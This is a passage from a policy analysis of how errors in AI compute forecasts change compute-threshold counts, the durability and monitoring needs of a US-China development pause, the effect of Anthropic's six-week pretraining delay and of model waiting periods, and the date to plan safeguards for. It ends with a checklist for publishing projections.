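| Pause agreement | Last month in which both countries would still comply | 24.9 | 18.9 | 12.9 |
| Six-week delay to a four-month training run | Finish compared with the original schedule | 23 weeks late | 6 weeks late | 3 weeks early |

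The 30 models and the 18.9 months come from published models, and the other figures follow from the assumptions explained below.

### More models than a threshold was meant for

Some governments place extra duties on developers of AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the first such threshold came in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP.

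Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models (those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or otherwise important) will exceed given levels of training compute. The researchers first project each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of the run. They then assume that the year's other models will be distributed below it as in the past, and count those above the threshold. Their median projection is about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030.

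Nobody can check the 2026 figure precisely, because developers now publish fewer details about training. Training compute was known for only 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023. Judging by public data, the count seems to be behind the projection. Epoch AI assumed that the largest run would grow 4.6x a year, which would have taken the record from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 to 2.3 × 10²⁷ a year later. Grok 4 still held the public record in mid-2026, though developers may have done larger runs in secret. An earlier projection was also slightly too fast. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* projected that the top models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 if compute kept growing 4x a year, but the first known model to do so, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025.

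At growth of 4.6x a year, compute doubles in about five and a half months. If every developer had half the projected compute, the number of models would reach each level roughly five and a half months later. A regulator who hired enough staff for 30 models at the start of 2027 would then have about 18 to supervise, or 47 if compute were double the projection. By 2030, there would be about 180 models with half the compute or 300 with double, instead of 235.

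Epoch AI's conservative scenario has 61 models above the threshold in 2030, and its aggressive scenario has 528. The count is more sensitive to how many notable models developers publish, and how they divide compute among them, than to investment in the largest training run. A regulator planning for 2030 should therefore pay more attention to the number of developers than to the supply of chips.

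A threshold that moves with the largest training run avoids most of the problem. If it covered every model trained with more than a tenth of that run's compute, it would cover about 11 new models in 2030 in the median projection, and doubling everyone's compute wouldn't change that number. But models of a given capability would quickly fall below the threshold. After two years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year, a developer could use a ninth of the compute to match a model that was just above the threshold. The new model's compute would be below a fixed threshold by a factor of 9, and below one that rose 4.6x a year by a factor of 190.

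### A pause that gets harder to enforce

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Under this proposal, called Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 and resume in 2040. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how long two countries would keep to such a pause. His main example is a three-year pause that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering.

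Compute doubles every six months in the model, including during the pause, and progress depends on its square root:

pace of progress = research productivity × √(research compute)

Quadrupling research compute therefore doubles the pace. One country leads and the other is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work while the leader stays paused, the gap closes through the follower's own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's ideas:

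monthly fall in the gap = follower's own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap

Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but its contribution shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader has those 12 months to discover the cheating and restart its own program.

The window shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply. Their AI capabilities stay frozen, but their chip stocks grow, so the later a country cheats, the faster it can progress.

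Whether a country cheats depends on its chance of getting away with it. In Gan's example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating is worth 3.2 if nobody discovers it in time, and an open race is worth 1.0. A discovered cheater ends up in the race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of escaping discovery is at most (2.5 − 1.0) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or 68%. If inspectors would discover cheating at a rate of m per month and the window is w months long, the chance of escape is e^(−m × w), which gives

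monitoring needed: m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

At m discoveries per month, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, while avoiding a race increases it by 1.5. Neither country will therefore accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056, discoveries per month.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Within the limit of 0.056? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
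| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The two conditions meet at month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months long. After that, the burden of monitoring strong enough to deter cheating outweighs the agreement's value to either country.

An error in the level of compute shifts this date by a fixed amount. If both countries had twice the projected compute and the same gap in capability, they would reach each stage in the model six months earlier, so the agreement would last until month 12.9. With half the projected compute, it would last until month 24.9. An error in the growth rate can shift the date further. Gan finds that it falls to month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months. If compute grew 2.5x a year, as quarterly chip sales have recently, the agreement would last until about month 28.

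The follower's share of compute may matter more than the total. In the main example, the follower's own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability. Because research speed is assumed to scale with the square root of compute, this corresponds to less than 2% of the leader's compute. China has about a tenth of the AI compute sold since 2022, so it has at least a ninth as much as the United States. If Chinese developers used their chips as productively as American developers do, their research would be at least a third as fast. Gan also tests followers whose research is 27% and 42% as fast, with correspondingly less diffusion, and the agreement then lasts only until month 8.0 and month 2.5, respectively.

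Someone negotiating a pause would gain more from cheaper inspections than from a better compute forecast. In Gan's scenario, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents any agreement. Gan says he had no evidence to guide the values he chose for survival and control, so these month figures are useful for comparing treaty terms but don't predict how long a treaty would last.

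Deterring a government is also a weaker standard than preventing a catastrophe. With the least monitoring that deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would require a discovery rate of 0.19 per month at the start of the pause, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

### Six weeks without pretraining

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a much smaller pause at the end of November 2026, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in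 *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. During the delay, the chips intended for pretraining can run experiments. His estimate is compatible with Amodei's statement, which was about Anthropic's position in a race rather than when AI becomes dangerous.

An error in projected compute supply would hide an effect this small. With half the expected chips, a training run planned to take four months would take eight, and the six-week delay would bring the total slip to 23 weeks. With twice the chips, the run would take two months and finish almost three weeks early despite the delay. Halving compute postpones the 1,000-fold milestone by at least three and a half months, about 40 times the effect of the pretraining delay.

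The six-week delay can still achieve its purpose, because the supply of chips doesn't change how long the security work takes. Compute matters to this plan mainly because more chips would allow a larger and possibly more dangerous model, which might need better security than Anthropic can build in six weeks. A developer can avoid relying on a compute forecast by starting the run only when the security work is finished, which Anthropic's plan allows because it says "at least" six weeks.

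Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, and 14 days by about four weeks. The results are similar, but they come from the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two, and both estimates are much shorter.

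The waits have so little effect because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The gap between the two models depends on how fast compute grows. If effective compute grows 10.8x a year, 60 days of growth multiplies it by about 1.5. If physical compute grows only 2x a year and algorithmic progress slows with it, the factor is about 1.2. A waiting period of fixed length therefore holds back less progress when compute grows slowly.

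### Early and late mistakes have different costs

An electricity planner who forecasts too little demand risks blackouts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that demand in California rose above planning targets during a heat wave in August 2020, which contributed to nearly half a million people losing power over two days. A planner who forecasts too much demand wastes money. When Washington's public utilities defaulted on the bonds for their unfinished reactors, the bonds lost nearly 90% of their value. Both mistakes are serious, but a region can recover from either. A planner can also favour projects that would be useful in most plausible futures, such as a power plant that seven of nine scenarios call for.

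A safety planner who underestimates future compute may expect dangerous AI too late and not have safeguards ready when it arrives. *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026) argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares waiting for clear danger to braking only near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may turn out weaker than expected.

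Overestimating future compute also harms safety planning. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028 and urges most people in AI safety policy to choose work that produces results within 6 to 12 months. If superintelligence is ten years away, anyone who followed this advice will have given up slower projects that had time to succeed.

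People disagree more about how much harm stopping development too early would do. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. This argument against halting development has little force against preparations such as better security, which a company can make early while development continues.

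The table shows how the best date to plan for changes when being late does more harm than being early. Suppose dangerous AI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2028, a 60% chance in 2030 and a 20% chance in 2032. Having safeguards ready a year too early does 1 unit of harm, and having them ready a year too late does 10.

| Safeguards ready in | Cost if AI arrives in 2028 | Cost if 2030 | Cost if 2032 | Expected cost |
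|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 2030 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 4.4 |
| 2032 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20.0 |

The median date is 2030, but planning for 2028 gives less than half the expected loss. If being a year early and being a year late each counted as a loss of 1, planning for 2030 would be best, with an expected loss of 0.8. Planning for 2028 becomes better than planning for 2030 when being a year late is more than four times as bad as being a year early.

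In general, the planner should accept a chance of being late equal to

cost of a year early ÷ (cost of a year early + cost of a year late)

With costs of 1 and 10, this is 9%. Such a planner needs to know the early end of a forecast more than its median. In Lifland's forecast for full automation of coding, for example, the important figure would be the 10% chance that it happens before mid-2027. If wolajacy is right about the cost of a pause, the same formula may favour halting development only after the median date. Two people who agree on a forecast can therefore still plan for different dates.

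### A checklist for publishing or reading a projection

Each item below would have prevented or exposed an error in an earlier projection.

- Label each number as a forecast, a scenario or a target. The IEA says that none of its scenarios is a forecast, but readers used its solar figures as forecasts anyway.
- Give an interval based on the errors of past projections, because a modeller's high and low cases can be too narrow. US gas production exceeded even the EIA's high case in some years.
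- State the starting level and the growth rate separately. Dean started too high and expected growth that was too slow, and the two errors nearly cancelled out in his total for 2025.
- Vary the inputs together and check what they add up to. When Epoch AI added up the power that all the training runs in its draft projection would need, the total for 2030 was unreasonably high. The researchers then cut the cost of the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median case.
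- Name the indicators that would change the projection, and set dates for revising it. The chip industry took about a decade to bring its clock speed targets into line with what chips could do. Epoch AI reports waits of tens of weeks for H100s and one to three years for very large data centres, so chip orders are a guide to next year's supply and construction sites to the years after that.
- Publish a score for every old projection, in the original units. The IEA raised its solar projections edition after edition, and a regular score would have exposed the one-sided error early.
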